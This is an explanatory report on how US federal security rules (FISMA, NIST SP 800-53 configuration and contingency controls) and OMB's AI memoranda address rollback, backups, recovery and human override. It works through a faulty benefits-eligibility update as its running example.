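# Rollback, recovery and human override in US federal security and AI rules

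## What are these rules, and whom do they bind?

US federal agencies work under two sets of rules that are relevant to undoing what software has done. The older set governs information security and covers nearly every civilian federal computer system. The newer set consists of memoranda on artificial intelligence from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. Neither set treats undoing as a separate subject, so if software wrongly changes thousands of federal records overnight, it takes some work to find which rule requires that someone be able to undo the changes.

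One line in OMB Circular A-130, the government-wide policy on managing federal information, comes closest to a direct answer. The 2016 text requires agencies to provide for the recovery of their systems "to a known state after a disruption, compromise, or failure". The circular doesn't define "disruption", "compromise" or "failure", so they carry their dictionary meanings. A power cut and a break-in both qualify. A program that ran smoothly on valid credentials but wrote wrong values all night is harder to classify, although an agency could reasonably call that a failure. The requirement also covers only the system, so it doesn't oblige anyone to halt the program while it runs or to remedy the harm to a person whose payment stopped.

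### Four meanings of "undo"

Suppose that a faulty update changes the income limit in a benefits agency's eligibility program, and that by morning the program has marked 8,000 people as ineligible. Undoing this could mean any of four jobs:

- Restoring settings: staff put back the old income limit and the earlier version of the program. This is rollback, the return to an earlier saved state.
- Restoring data: staff return the 8,000 records to what they were, usually from a backup. Rollback can apply to data too. Recovery is the wider job of getting a system's function and data back after something has gone wrong.
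- Stopping an action: someone halts the program at record 500, before it reaches the rest. A person's power to do so is an override. A built-in response that limits the harm when nobody is watching is a fail-safe.
- Correcting a decision for the person harmed: the agency reverses the finding, pays what it owes and tells the recipient. This is a remedy.

Finishing one of these jobs leaves the others undone. Restoring the old income limit does not correct the 8,000 records. Reloading the database from the previous evening's copy corrects them, but it also erases every valid change that arrived overnight. Even once the records are correct, the missed payments still have to be sent.

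The security rules mainly cover settings and data, while the AI memoranda mainly cover stopping AI systems and providing remedies. The memoranda impose those duties only where AI heavily influences a serious decision. If the eligibility program has a wrong number in it but uses no AI, the memoranda do not apply, and the recipient has whatever appeal the benefit program's own law provides.

### From the statute to a single control

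The security rules start with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law with the same initials. FISMA requires each agency to run an agency-wide security program, including plans to keep its systems running during disruptions. This duty extends to systems that a contractor or another agency runs on the agency's behalf, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2006) explained in a bulletin on the earlier act. Congress left the technical detail to NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and Circular A-130 orders agencies to apply what NIST writes.

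An agency first rates the system. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, it asks how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. The statute defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, so the overnight change to the benefit records is a loss of integrity. Availability may be unaffected, since the database can stay online while returning wrong answers.

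The three ratings then collapse into one. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, writes a system's security category in this form, filled in here for the benefits database:

SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The highest of the three values sets the impact level of the whole system, a rule that NIST calls the high water mark. The benefits database is a moderate-impact system. Most systems that hold personal records will be at least moderate-impact, because the White House tells agencies that they should generally rate such systems moderate or high for confidentiality.

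FIPS 200 also sets mandatory minimum requirements in seventeen areas, two of which matter most for rollback and recovery. Under configuration management, agencies must establish and maintain "baseline configurations", meaning the approved and documented build of each system. Under contingency planning, they must have working plans for emergency response, backup operations and disaster recovery. NIST notes that FISMA allows no waivers from these standards. But each requirement is a sentence or two long, and they don't specify how many old configurations to keep or how often to back up data.

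Agencies look up safeguards in NIST's catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53. It sorts several hundred safeguards, called controls, into twenty families. For instance, CP-9 is the ninth control in the contingency planning family, and CP-9(1) is a control enhancement, a numbered addition to CP-9. NIST still amends the catalog in small releases, most recently on 27 August 2025.

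An agency does not have to adopt a control just because it is in the catalog. A companion volume, NIST's SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), lists the controls assigned to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Each of these three lists is called a control baseline, which is unrelated to a baseline configuration. Some controls are on none of the lists, and an agency adopts those only if it judges that it needs them. Circular A-130 requires agencies to apply the lists, but "tailored as appropriate".

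### Tailoring and the blanks

Tailoring is how an agency fits a control baseline to a particular system. The agency can add controls, substitute others that give comparable protection, or drop controls that do not fit. An overlay, which is a published set of adjustments for one kind of technology or use, can make some of these changes in advance and may be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST requires the agency to account for every control in the baseline, record the reason for each omission in the system's security plan, and have responsible officials approve it. The agency may not remove a control that a law or policy requires, and OMB can also forbid the removal of particular controls.

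Tailoring can reduce a system's recovery requirements. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, 31 of them from the contingency planning family. If a system is moderate-impact because of confidentiality or integrity but has a low availability rating, the agency may reduce these to the low baseline, or drop them where that baseline has no counterpart. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken protection for the system's security-relevant information.

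The benefits database fits that description exactly. The candidates for removal include the alternate storage site (CP-6) and CP-10(2), the enhancement that covers transaction recovery in systems that process transactions, but not the ordinary backup control, CP-9. The classification suits the overnight case poorly, because the agency would still badly want to reverse a night's transactions even though the database never went down. An agency that follows the guidance to the letter could remove one of the more useful tools for dealing with a loss of integrity.

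The controls that remain after tailoring often contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. CP-9, for example, requires an agency to back up user data, system data and system documentation, but leaves the agency to fill in how often to back up each one. The frequency must fit two targets that the agency also sets: the recovery point objective, which is how much recent work it accepts losing, and the recovery time objective, which is how long the system may stay down.

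One agency might set the backup frequency for its user data to "daily" and another to "weekly", with copies made on Sunday evening. If the faulty program runs on Thursday night, the first agency can go back to Wednesday evening or later. The second can go back only to Sunday, and must then re-enter four days of valid work or find another way to separate good changes from bad. Both may comply with CP-9. Once an agency has chosen a value, NIST treats it as a permanent part of the control, so the first agency must make daily copies. A reader has to check a system's security plan to learn what CP-9 requires of that system.

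NIST built the control baselines without assuming that an organization faces insider threats, and it advises agencies that do face them to add controls. Software that goes wrong while using legitimate access resembles an insider more than an outside attacker, so the baseline controls may not be enough.

### Authorization to operate

Before a system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, which the White House defines as an explicit acceptance of the system's risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. The official works from a package that includes the security plan, an assessment of whether the controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official who signs therefore sees, and is accountable for, the tailored list, the filled-in blanks and any dropped recovery controls.

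By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk but does not certify that the agency can undo any particular mistake. Agencies must reauthorize a system when time or events require it, and many move to ongoing authorization, in which the official reviews risk continuously or at set intervals.

Each authorization also has a boundary, which includes the components of one system but excludes separately authorized systems connected to it. The White House gives agencies wide latitude in setting that boundary. If the eligibility program is in one system and the payment records are in another, two officials may have accepted different risks based on different recovery plans. The authorizing official must approve connections to other systems, and that review is the natural time to check whether the two plans are compatible.

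### Systems outside the security rules

FISMA's standards do not bind national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence, military command and control, or weapons, and systems that must protect classified information at all times. NIST refers their operators to separate instructions from the Committee on National Security Systems, which may draw on the same catalog. The exemption depends more on the system than on the department that runs it. A payroll or personnel system does not qualify merely because the armed forces depend on it, so much of the Defense Department's routine administration stays under the ordinary rules.

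Cloud vendors come in by another door, through FedRAMP, the program that applies the SP 800-53 controls to commercial cloud services.

### The AI memoranda

The AI rules have a much shorter chain of authority. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told OMB to issue guidance, which it did in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. OMB replaced that on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the current memorandum, which is usually cited as M-25-21. OMB's director, Vought, addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. The memorandum requires, among other things, human oversight, fail-safes and a route of appeal for what it calls high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

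These rules are instructions from one part of the government to the rest. Vought writes that memorandum M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone whose benefits an AI system wrongly cut off would therefore need another law to support a legal claim, even if the agency plainly ignored the memorandum.

M-25-21 applies to the part of a system that uses AI. It does not displace general policy, which governs the rest of the system. For example, an AI model that picks which records to change comes under the memorandum, while the database holding those records and the database's backups stay under the security rules. An agency may therefore have to comply with both for the same update.

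M-25-21's exclusions differ somewhat from those in the security rules. The memorandum does not cover AI that serves as a component of a national security system. President Trump gave national security agencies their own directive in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Vought exempts intelligence agencies from some requirements, such as publishing an AI strategy, but leaves others in place for their AI outside national security systems. The memorandum's definition of an agency excludes the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for agency use.

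M-25-21 appears to remain in force. The titles of the memoranda the White House issued from February to late June 2026 don't suggest a replacement. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was still sorting uses of AI by whether they needed closer risk management. It concluded that some uses in hiring probably did not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

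Newer documents may use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs agencies to make this change. It applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so both terms currently cover the same technologies, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

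The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose legislation on the term, so the statutory wording could change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that most officials were complying, but some agencies' pages used both terms side by side. A federal policy on "SI" may therefore cover the same systems that M-25-21 calls AI, and this report continues to use "AI".

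## When must a federal system be able to return to an earlier configuration?

An agency must keep earlier versions of a system's approved configuration, so that staff can go back to them, if it rates the system moderate- or high-impact. This requirement doesn't apply to low-impact systems. It comes from a single enhancement, CM-2(3), in the configuration management family of NIST's catalog. Other controls in the family govern changes to a system, and they affect how useful CM-2(3) is when something breaks. For example, if nobody recorded a change, staff may not know which earlier version they need.

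The table shows the lowest impact level at which NIST assigns each control. Each control also applies at all higher levels.

| Control | What the agency must do | Starts at |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Maintain a current baseline configuration | Low |
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier baseline configurations | Moderate |
| CM-3 | Review, approve and record changes | Moderate |
| CM-3(2) | Test changes before finalizing them | Moderate |
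| CM-4 | Analyze the security and privacy impact of changes | Low |
| CM-4(2) | Check the affected controls after a change | Moderate |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Low |
| CM-6 | Establish and control secure settings | Low |
| CM-6(2) | Respond to unauthorized changes to settings | High |

### How a change gets into a system

Under CM-2, an agency must document a system's current baseline configuration and keep it under configuration control. NIST describes the baseline as covering the system's components, network layout and operating procedures, and how the system implements its security controls. The agency must review and update the baseline at an interval and in circumstances that it specifies, and whenever it installs or upgrades a component. Each update therefore leaves a previous version that staff might later want to restore.

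CM-3 sets up the approval process. The agency first decides which types of change it will control. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, document the decision, and keep records of the change for a period that it chooses. Many agencies give this job to a configuration control board. Any type of change that the agency chooses not to control can bypass the board.

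CM-3(2) also requires the agency to test, validate and document a change before finalizing it. NIST recognizes that testing can interrupt a service, so staff may have to take the system offline during a planned outage or test on a replica. For high-impact systems, CM-3(1) requires an automated mechanism that blocks a change until it has the designated approvals.

CM-4 requires staff to analyze each change's potential security and privacy impacts before making it. The analysis must come before any approval under CM-3, because the people approving the change must consider it. CM-4 applies to low-impact systems even though CM-3 does not, so staff may have to analyze a change that no board has to approve. The analysis covers only security and privacy, so an analyst could properly conclude that a new income limit creates no problem in either area without checking whether the limit matches the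 law.

CM-5 covers who can make the change. The agency must define and enforce physical restrictions, such as a locked server room, and logical ones, such as account permissions. It can also limit changes to set times. An optional enhancement, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and implement selected changes, but no control baseline includes it.

Some agencies go beyond the baselines. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) includes two controls that NIST does not assign to any impact level: CM-3(7), a review of past changes to find unauthorized ones, and CM-5(5), a limit on who has the privileges to change a live system.

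CM-6 covers settings, which NIST defines as adjustable parameters that affect a system's security, privacy or functionality. An agency must choose the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its work, document any exceptions, and control later changes. These settings become part of the baseline configuration, so an agency that keeps an old baseline configuration should have the old settings too.

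For high-impact systems, CM-6(2) requires a response to unauthorized changes in whichever settings the agency specifies. NIST's examples of responses include alerting staff, restoring the established settings and, in extreme cases, halting the affected processing. Of everything in CM-2 through CM-6, this comes closest to requiring an actual return to an earlier state. But the agency chooses the response, and an alert alone could satisfy the text. CM-6(2) also doesn't apply to a mistaken setting that the board approved, because it covers only unauthorized changes.

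### What CM-2(3) requires

CM-2(3) requires an agency to keep "previous versions of baseline configurations of the system to support rollback" and lets the agency choose how many. The current version of the catalog, 5.2.0, has the same wording, as FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* shows.

A baseline configuration is a specification, but NIST's explanatory note, which it calls the discussion, suggests that an agency has to keep more than old documents. The note lists hardware, software, firmware, configuration files, configuration records and associated documentation. Keeping the software itself makes sense, because a document naming version 4.1 of a program is of little help if nobody has a copy of that version. The list does not include the records that a system processes, such as benefit cases, which the backup controls cover instead.

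NIST sets no minimum number of versions, so keeping one would comply. FedRAMP doesn't set a number for cloud vendors either. Because the requirement is defined in versions rather than days, how far back an agency can go depends on how often it updates the system.

Suppose an agency revises its baseline configuration every Monday and keeps three earlier versions. If one Monday's revision introduces a fault, the agency discards the last good version three Mondays later. If staff take a month to notice the fault, every version they have kept will contain it. An agency that keeps *n* earlier versions loses the last good one at the *n*th revision after the fault. A frequently updated system needs more saved versions than one that changes twice a year, especially if its errors surface slowly.

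If an agency no longer has the version it needs, staff may be able to reconstruct the old configuration from the records that CM-3 requires. The agency keeps these records for a set period, so they can outlast the versions they describe. Reconstruction will usually be slower and less certain than reinstalling a saved copy.

On a low-impact system, the agency must still document its current configuration, but it may overwrite the previous one as soon as it adopts the new one. Ordinary backups might preserve the old version, but the configuration controls don't require the agency to keep it.

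A saved version may also no longer work. An old program may expect a database layout that a later update changed, or depend on a security certificate that has since expired. CM-2 through CM-6 do not require an agency to practice going back. CM-3(2) requires the agency to test a new version before installing it, but that test reveals little about whether the old one will run afterwards. An agency could satisfy CM-2(3) for years and discover during a failure that none of its saved versions will start.

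Returning to an earlier configuration is itself a change, so for a moderate-impact system the agency should approve, analyze and test the reversal too. CM-3 has no exception for emergencies, although the agency decides when its board meets and can write a faster process into its procedures. The controls don't require the agency to approve and test the reversal along with the original change, but they allow it, and it's sensible to do so while there is no pressure to hurry.

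### What Release 5.2.0 added

NIST revised the catalog in August 2025 because of problems with software updates. It published the revision, Release 5.2.0, in response to Executive Order 14306 on strengthening the nation's cybersecurity. NIST explained at the time that installing a security fix quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but a hastily tested fix may break the system. Victoria Pillitteri, the NIST computer scientist who led the project, said that the institute wanted to help organizations while "minimizing the risk of a patch creating unintended consequences".

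The release's main additions deal with finding the cause of a failure, designing systems to survive one, and checking that software is genuine. They don't require agencies to be able to reverse a bad update.

SI-2(7) requires root cause analysis, but neither the enhancement nor its discussion mentions reverting an update. The agency must identify the underlying cause of an issue or failure, develop and carry out actions to address it, and monitor whether they work. According to the discussion reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-2(7) Root Cause Analysis*, the severity of the incident should determine the method and how quickly the agency acts. The analysis should include a timeline, missed warning signs, key decisions and mitigations. An agency could count going back to the old version as a mitigation, but much of the work would come after the system was running again.

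SA-24 concerns the design of systems that can withstand attacks and other adversity. It requires an agency to define its own resiliency goals, objectives, techniques, implementation approaches and design principles, and then implement those it has selected. csf.tools' *SA-24* includes restoring "mission or business functions during and after adversity" among the aims. An agency could do that by returning to an earlier version, switching to a spare system or having staff process cases by hand. SA-24 doesn't mention reverting an update, and an agency could define all five items without providing for it.

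The revised SI-7(12), which appears in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(12) Integrity Verification*, requires an agency to verify the integrity of any software it specifies before that software runs. The earlier wording, which is still in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, covered only software that users had installed. Staff might compare a program's checksum, a short value computed from the file, with the one the vendor published. If someone has altered the file, the values should differ.

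This check would not catch a faulty update that came from the vendor, because the file would match the published checksum. But it could help with a rollback, since staff can use it to confirm that nobody has tampered with a saved copy before they reinstall it. SI-7(12) doesn't mention that use or any other aspect of reverting an update.

SI-2(7), SA-24 and SI-7(12) are not in any control baseline. NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged when it issued the release that added the first two, so those started out as optional and SI-7(12) remained optional.

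The release may have more practical effect through its changes to the discussion of SI-2, the main control on fixing software flaws. SI-2 applies at every impact level and already requires agencies to test security fixes for side effects before installing them. According to Open Security Architecture's *SI-02 Flaw Remediation*, the revised discussion suggests that agencies consider a controlled patching environment for critical systems and a staggered deployment, in which some machines receive an update before others. If an update breaks the first 50 of 1,000 machines, the agency can stop and repair only those. But the discussion contains no advice on restoring the old version.

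### Keeping old versions while removing them

Another enhancement, SI-2(6), appears to conflict with CM-2(3). It requires an agency to remove previous versions of specified software and firmware after installing the updated versions. Old software often contains the flaw that the update fixed, and NIST warns that attackers may exploit versions that remain on the system. SI-2(6) is not in any control baseline, so many agencies will never face the conflict, but an agency that adopts it for a moderate-impact system seems to be required both to keep the old version and to delete it.

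The two texts leave room to do both. CM-2(3) requires the agency to keep earlier versions but does not specify where. SI-2(6) requires removal, and its discussion is concerned with copies left on the system. An agency can therefore store the old version somewhere else, using steps like these:

1. Before the update, staff save the old program, its settings and its documentation in a protected store that the live system can't run software from. They do this first because some products delete the old version automatically.
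2. They record a checksum for the saved copy and restrict who can retrieve it.
3. They install the update and confirm that it works.
4. They remove the old version from the live machines.

The term "the system" is somewhat ambiguous. If the store is inside the same authorization boundary as the live machines, a strict assessor might consider the old version still present. Placing the store in a separately authorized system avoids that argument. SI-2(6) also applies only to the components the agency specifies, so the agency could instead leave out a component that it must be able to roll back immediately. That would be a riskier choice for software exposed to the internet.

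Storing the old version elsewhere makes going back slower, because staff must copy it onto the machines again. Wherever it is stored, restoring it reopens any security hole that the update fixed. SI-2 requires agencies to install security-relevant updates within a set period after their release, so an agency that goes back may soon be overdue. It would need to press the vendor for a corrected fix and limit the exposure in the meantime, perhaps by disconnecting the affected feature from the internet.

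### A faulty rule file

The earlier benefits agency example shows how far these controls reach. The agency's eligibility program reads income limits from a rule file, and the system is moderate-impact. The monthly limit for a household of three is due to rise from $2,800 to $2,880, but the employee who writes the change request enters the digits in the wrong order, as $2,088.

An analyst checks the change for security and privacy impacts, as CM-4 requires, and finds none. Testers run two sample households through the program, one earning $1,500 and one earning $4,000. The program correctly accepts the first and rejects the second, so the test doesn't reveal the error. The board approves the change, and an authorized employee installs the new file as version 13 on Thursday afternoon. That night the program marks 8,000 people ineligible, all from households with incomes between $2,088 and $2,880.

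The agency may have complied with every configuration control up to this point. Tools that look for unauthorized changes would not raise an alarm either, because the installed file matches the approved request. If the request had contained the right figure and the employee had mistyped it during installation, the file would differ from what the board approved, and comparing the two could expose the mistake.

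On Friday morning caseworkers notice the rejections. Staff retrieve version 12, which the agency has kept under CM-2(3). They get emergency approval, test the file, this time with incomes close to the limit, and reinstall it. They then check that the affected security and privacy controls still work, as CM-4(2) requires. By lunchtime the program is using the old limit again.

This sequence depends on what the agency chose, long before, to control as configuration. CM-3 lets the agency determine which types of change it controls. Its configuration management plan, which CM-9 also requires for moderate-impact systems, defines the items it manages as configuration. A rule file fits easily among the "configuration files" in NIST's discussion of CM-2(3). But an agency might keep its income limits in a database table and treat them as ordinary data. Changing a limit there would affect the public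 in the same way as changing it in a rule file, but an employee could do it without going to the board, and CM-2(3) would not require the agency to keep the old value.

Even when the rollback works, it restores the old limit of $2,800 in version 12. This undoes the lawful increase along with the mistake, so the program will wrongly reject anyone whose household earns between $2,800 and $2,880 until staff prepare and install a correct version 14.

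Restoring version 12 also leaves the 8,000 findings in the case database. Rerunning the program with the correct file could reset them, but only if the program reconsiders people it has already marked ineligible, and some programs would skip those people as closed cases.

The configuration controls do help staff find the affected people. The records kept under CM-3 should show when version 13 went into use and when version 12 replaced it. Staff can list the decisions made between those times and recheck every household with an income between $2,088 and $2,880. This would be easier if the program recorded which version of the rule file it used for each decision, but CM-2 through CM-6 don't require this. If the agency has adopted SI-2(7), it must also investigate why the tests included no household near the limit.

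SI-18, a control outside the configuration family, does cover the records themselves. It requires an agency to check personal information for accuracy at intervals the agency sets, and to correct or delete anything inaccurate. A false finding of ineligibility about a named person would seem to count as inaccurate personal information. NIST includes SI-18 in a separate privacy baseline, which applies regardless of a system's impact level. The same baseline includes SI-18(4), which requires the agency to correct or delete personal information when the person requests it. Neither provision requires the agency to send the missed payments. SI-18(5) covers telling people that the agency has corrected their records, but it is not in the privacy baseline.

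## What data must be backed up, and how fast must it be restored?

Agencies must back up every federal system, even a low-impact one, and have a plan for restoring it. These duties come from the contingency planning family of NIST's catalog and cover the records that the configuration controls leave out. No government-wide rule sets how often to back up a system or how soon it must work again after a failure, so the agency decides both for each system.

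The table shows the lowest impact level at which NIST assigns each control. The last column marks the controls that support only availability, which an agency may be able to reduce or drop through tailoring.

| Control | What the agency must do | Starts at | Supports only availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-2 | Write a contingency plan with recovery objectives | Low | No |
| CP-4 | Test the plan | Low | No |
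| CP-6 | Set up an alternate storage site for backups | Moderate | Yes |
| CP-9 | Back up user data, system data and documentation | Low | No |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are readable and intact | Moderate | No |
| CP-9(2) | Restore selected functions from a sample of backups | High | Yes |
| CP-9(3) | Store critical software separately | High | Yes |
| CP-9(5) | Send backups to the alternate site within a set time | High | Yes |
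| CP-9(8) | Protect backups with cryptography | Moderate | No |
| CP-10 | Return the system to a known state after a failure | Low | No |
| CP-10(2) | Provide transaction recovery | Moderate | Yes |
| CP-10(4) | Be able to restore components within set times | High | Yes |

Even after tailoring, the benefits agency from the earlier example must make, test and encrypt backups. If it drops CP-6, it could keep all the backups in the same building as the database, but CP-9 would still require it to protect their availability.

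### From the plan to a working system

The process starts with a contingency plan. Under CP-2, the plan must identify the essential functions that depend on the system, set recovery objectives and priorities, and list who does what, with contact details. It must also explain how the agency will keep essential functions going during an outage and eventually restore the whole system with its security controls intact. NIST notes that some systems can provide the continuity an agency wants without recovering fully, and it lists a return to manual work among the options.

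CP-9 covers backups of system-level and user-level information. System-level information includes the operating system, applications, licenses and the system's current state. User-level information is everything else, including the benefit cases. For user-level information, the agency chooses which components to back up and how often. If it left out a server, CP-9 would not require it to back up the case records there. CP-9 also doesn't specify how long the agency must keep each copy.

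CP-6 requires moderate- and high-impact systems to have an alternate storage site in a different place from the primary one. CP-6(1) requires enough separation to make the two sites less susceptible to the same threats. NIST's examples are natural disasters, structural failures, hostile attacks and "errors of omission or commission". Distance helps with a flood or a fire, but NIST acknowledges that it matters less for hostile attacks. It probably also matters little for errors, because if an agency sends a copy of its database to another state every night, the copy includes any wrong values.

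Three enhancements add detail about storing the copies:

- CP-9(5) requires the agency to transfer backups to the alternate site within a set time and at a set rate. It starts at high impact. A moderate-impact system needs an alternate site too, but the baseline doesn't specify how soon each copy must arrive there.
- CP-9(3), also for high-impact systems, requires separate storage for critical software and security-related information, either in another facility or in a fire-rated container away from the live system. Restored data is of little use if the agency has lost the software that reads it.
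- CP-9(8) requires cryptography to prevent unauthorized people from reading or changing the backups that the agency specifies. It applies from moderate impact. NIST advises agencies to think about how they manage the keys, since an encrypted backup is unreadable if the only key was on the server that failed.

CP-10 requires the agency to provide for recovery and reconstitution of a system after a failure. Recovery restores the functions that people depend on, and reconstitution then returns the system to full operation. During reconstitution, staff turn off temporary arrangements, check the restored system and restart its monitoring, and the agency reauthorizes the system if necessary.

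For high-impact systems, CP-10(4) also requires agencies to be able to restore components within set times, using protected information that represents a known working state. One method is reimaging, in which staff replace everything on a machine with a saved standard copy. The earlier configurations an agency keeps under CM-2(3) can supply that copy.

### The arithmetic of recovery objectives

Backup and recovery depend mostly on two numbers. The recovery point objective is how much recent work, measured in time, an agency accepts losing, and the recovery time objective is how long a system may stay down. The backup frequency in CP-9 and the recovery deadline in CP-10 must each fit both objectives.

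Suppose that an agency backs up a database at midnight and that a disk fails at 15:00. The recovery point objective is 24 hours. Staff restore the midnight copy, so the agency loses everything that people entered during the last 15 hours:

15:00 − 00:00 = 15 hours lost, against 24 hours allowed

The agency has met its objective, but if caseworkers made 400 updates an hour from 08:00, 2,800 updates are gone. Losing 15 quiet hours on a Sunday would count the same, because the objective measures time rather than records. It also doesn't require anyone to re-enter the lost work. Members of the public who applied online that morning may have to apply again if no other copy of their applications exists.

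A daily backup does not quite guarantee a 24-hour recovery point, because copying takes time. Suppose that each midnight backup takes three hours to finish, and that the disk fails just before 03:00 on Tuesday. Tuesday's copy is incomplete, so staff must go back to midnight on Monday, 27 hours earlier. In general:

Worst-case loss = time between backups + time until a new copy is usable

To lose no more than 24 hours of data, this agency would have to start a backup at least every 21 hours. In practice it would probably make two a day, which would limit the worst-case loss to 15 hours.

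The recovery time objective limits how long a system can be down after a failure. If the objective is eight hours, a database that fails at 15:00 must be working again by 23:00. If the database holds 4,000 gigabytes and staff can restore 400 gigabytes an hour, copying alone takes ten hours, and staff must also diagnose the fault and replace the disk. The agency would then have to buy faster equipment, keep a spare system ready or accept a longer objective.

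These calculations assume that the latest backup is good, which is usually true when a disk fails but may not be when a program has been writing wrong values. Suppose a program starts writing wrong values at 02:00 on Monday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Friday. The last clean copy is from 00:00 on Monday, so restoring it would discard 105 hours of work, even though the agency made every daily backup on time. If the agency keeps only the three most recent copies, none of them is clean. More frequent backups reduce the loss from a sudden failure, but the agency needs to keep copies longer to recover from errors it notices late. CP-9 lets the agency decide how long to keep them.

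### Recovering transactions

CP-10(2) applies to transactions within a database. A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect or not at all. For example, a payment program might record a payment as sent and then reduce the balance of the fund it came from. If only the first change went through, the accounts would be wrong.

The enhancement requires agencies to implement transaction recovery for any "transaction-based" system, such as a database. In the discussion, NIST names two mechanisms, transaction rollback and transaction journaling.

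Transaction rollback cancels a transaction that did not finish. If the power fails after the payment program records a payment but before it reduces the balance, the database removes the payment record when it restarts. Transaction rollback is much narrower than rollback in the general sense, because it cannot cancel a transaction that the database has committed, meaning saved as final. The 8,000 findings of ineligibility in the benefits example had been committed by morning, so transaction rollback could not remove them.

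Transaction journaling keeps a running log of changes, which can reduce the loss from the 15:00 disk failure. Staff restore the midnight backup and then replay the journal, which repeats the day's changes in order. If the journal was on a different disk, the agency might lose a minute of work instead of 15 hours.

A journal can also help with a faulty program. Suppose the eligibility program began its run at 01:00 on Friday and staff discovered the problem at 09:00. They have at least two ways to proceed:

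- They can restore the midnight backup and replay the journal up to 00:59. This removes every wrong finding but also all the valid work from the next eight hours, which someone must then add back.
- They can leave the database running and write the old values back into the 8,000 records. This keeps the valid work, but it is possible only if the journal recorded the old values and which program made each change.

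If a caseworker reopened one of the cases at 08:30 and corrected it by hand, the automatic reversal in the second method could overwrite that correction. Staff would need to separate the records that nobody has changed since the faulty run from those that need individual review.

CP-10(2) does not guarantee that either method will be available. It doesn't require the agency to use a journal, record old values in it or keep it for any length of time. A database that only cancels unfinished transactions after a crash would arguably comply. Nothing in the contingency planning family requires an agency to be able to reverse selected completed transactions while leaving others alone.

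### Does a wrong but authorized change count?

The duty in CP-10 applies "after a disruption, compromise, or failure". Circular A-130 uses almost the same wording, and neither defines the three words. It is therefore unclear whether the duty applies when an authorized person or program makes a change that turns out to be wrong but the system keeps running.

On a narrow reading, the duty to recover a system applies only when the system stops working, a component breaks or an intruder gets in. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) offers the best support for this reading. It describes contingency planning as a way to reduce the risk that systems and services become unavailable, and its examples of disruptions range from a short power outage or disk failure to a fire. The guide also directs planners to match their strategies to the system's availability rating,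 and a database full of wrong answers may still be fully available.

The deadline in CP-10 also suits outages, which people notice almost at once. The agency must provide for recovery within a set time after the event. If an agency discovers a wrong change three weeks after it was made and its recovery time objective is 24 hours, the deadline will have passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

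On a broad reading, "failure" includes a failure to produce correct results. CP-10 does not limit the word to hardware or outages, and NIST lists software failures among the events that agencies can simulate in contingency training. In its discussion of recovery tests, NIST also says that a system's "known state" includes its data as well as its hardware and programs, so a system with wrong data could be outside that state.

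The control baselines give this reading some further support, because NIST leaves CP-10 off its list of controls that support only availability, which suggests that CP-10 also protects integrity. The statute's definition of integrity also supports it, because a modification can be "improper" even if the person who made it had permission. The reference to errors of omission or commission in CP-6(1) is weaker evidence, because that enhancement is about how far apart to put two storage sites.

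The broad reading seems better when software malfunctions. If a bug makes the eligibility program misread incomes, the program has failed in the ordinary sense. The rule file with the $2,088 limit is a harder case, because the program applied the approved limit correctly and the mistake was in the change request. One could call that a failure of the whole system, including the people who run it, but an agency could reasonably disagree. AI agents that make mistakes while using valid permissions raise the same problem.

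CP-9 requires backups regardless of what goes wrong, but the choice of reading affects whether anyone has planned to use them to correct wrong data. An agency that takes the narrow reading could omit wrong data from its contingency plan, recovery objectives and tests, and an auditor would struggle to identify a breach of CP-10. An agency can avoid the dispute by listing large-scale incorrect changes in its contingency plan as a trigger for the plan, and by measuring recovery time from when staff discover the error.

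Even the broad reading requires only a return to "a known state". Last night's backup is a known state, so an agency could comply by restoring it, even though that would lose the day's valid work.

### How much testing the controls require

CP-4 requires an agency to test its contingency plan, review the results and start corrective action if needed. It applies at every impact level, but the agency chooses how often to test and what type of test to use. NIST lists methods that range from checklists to simulations that fully interrupt the system. One common method is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined failure without restoring anything. In a functional exercise, staff carry out recovery tasks.

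The enhancements on testing backups apply to systems rated moderate impact or higher. CP-9(1) requires tests of whether the storage media are reliable and the information on them is intact. NIST suggests retrieving a random sample of backup files, decrypting them and comparing them with the same information at the primary site. This would expose a damaged tape or a missing key. A wrong income finding would go undetected because the backup and the live database would contain the same wrong value.

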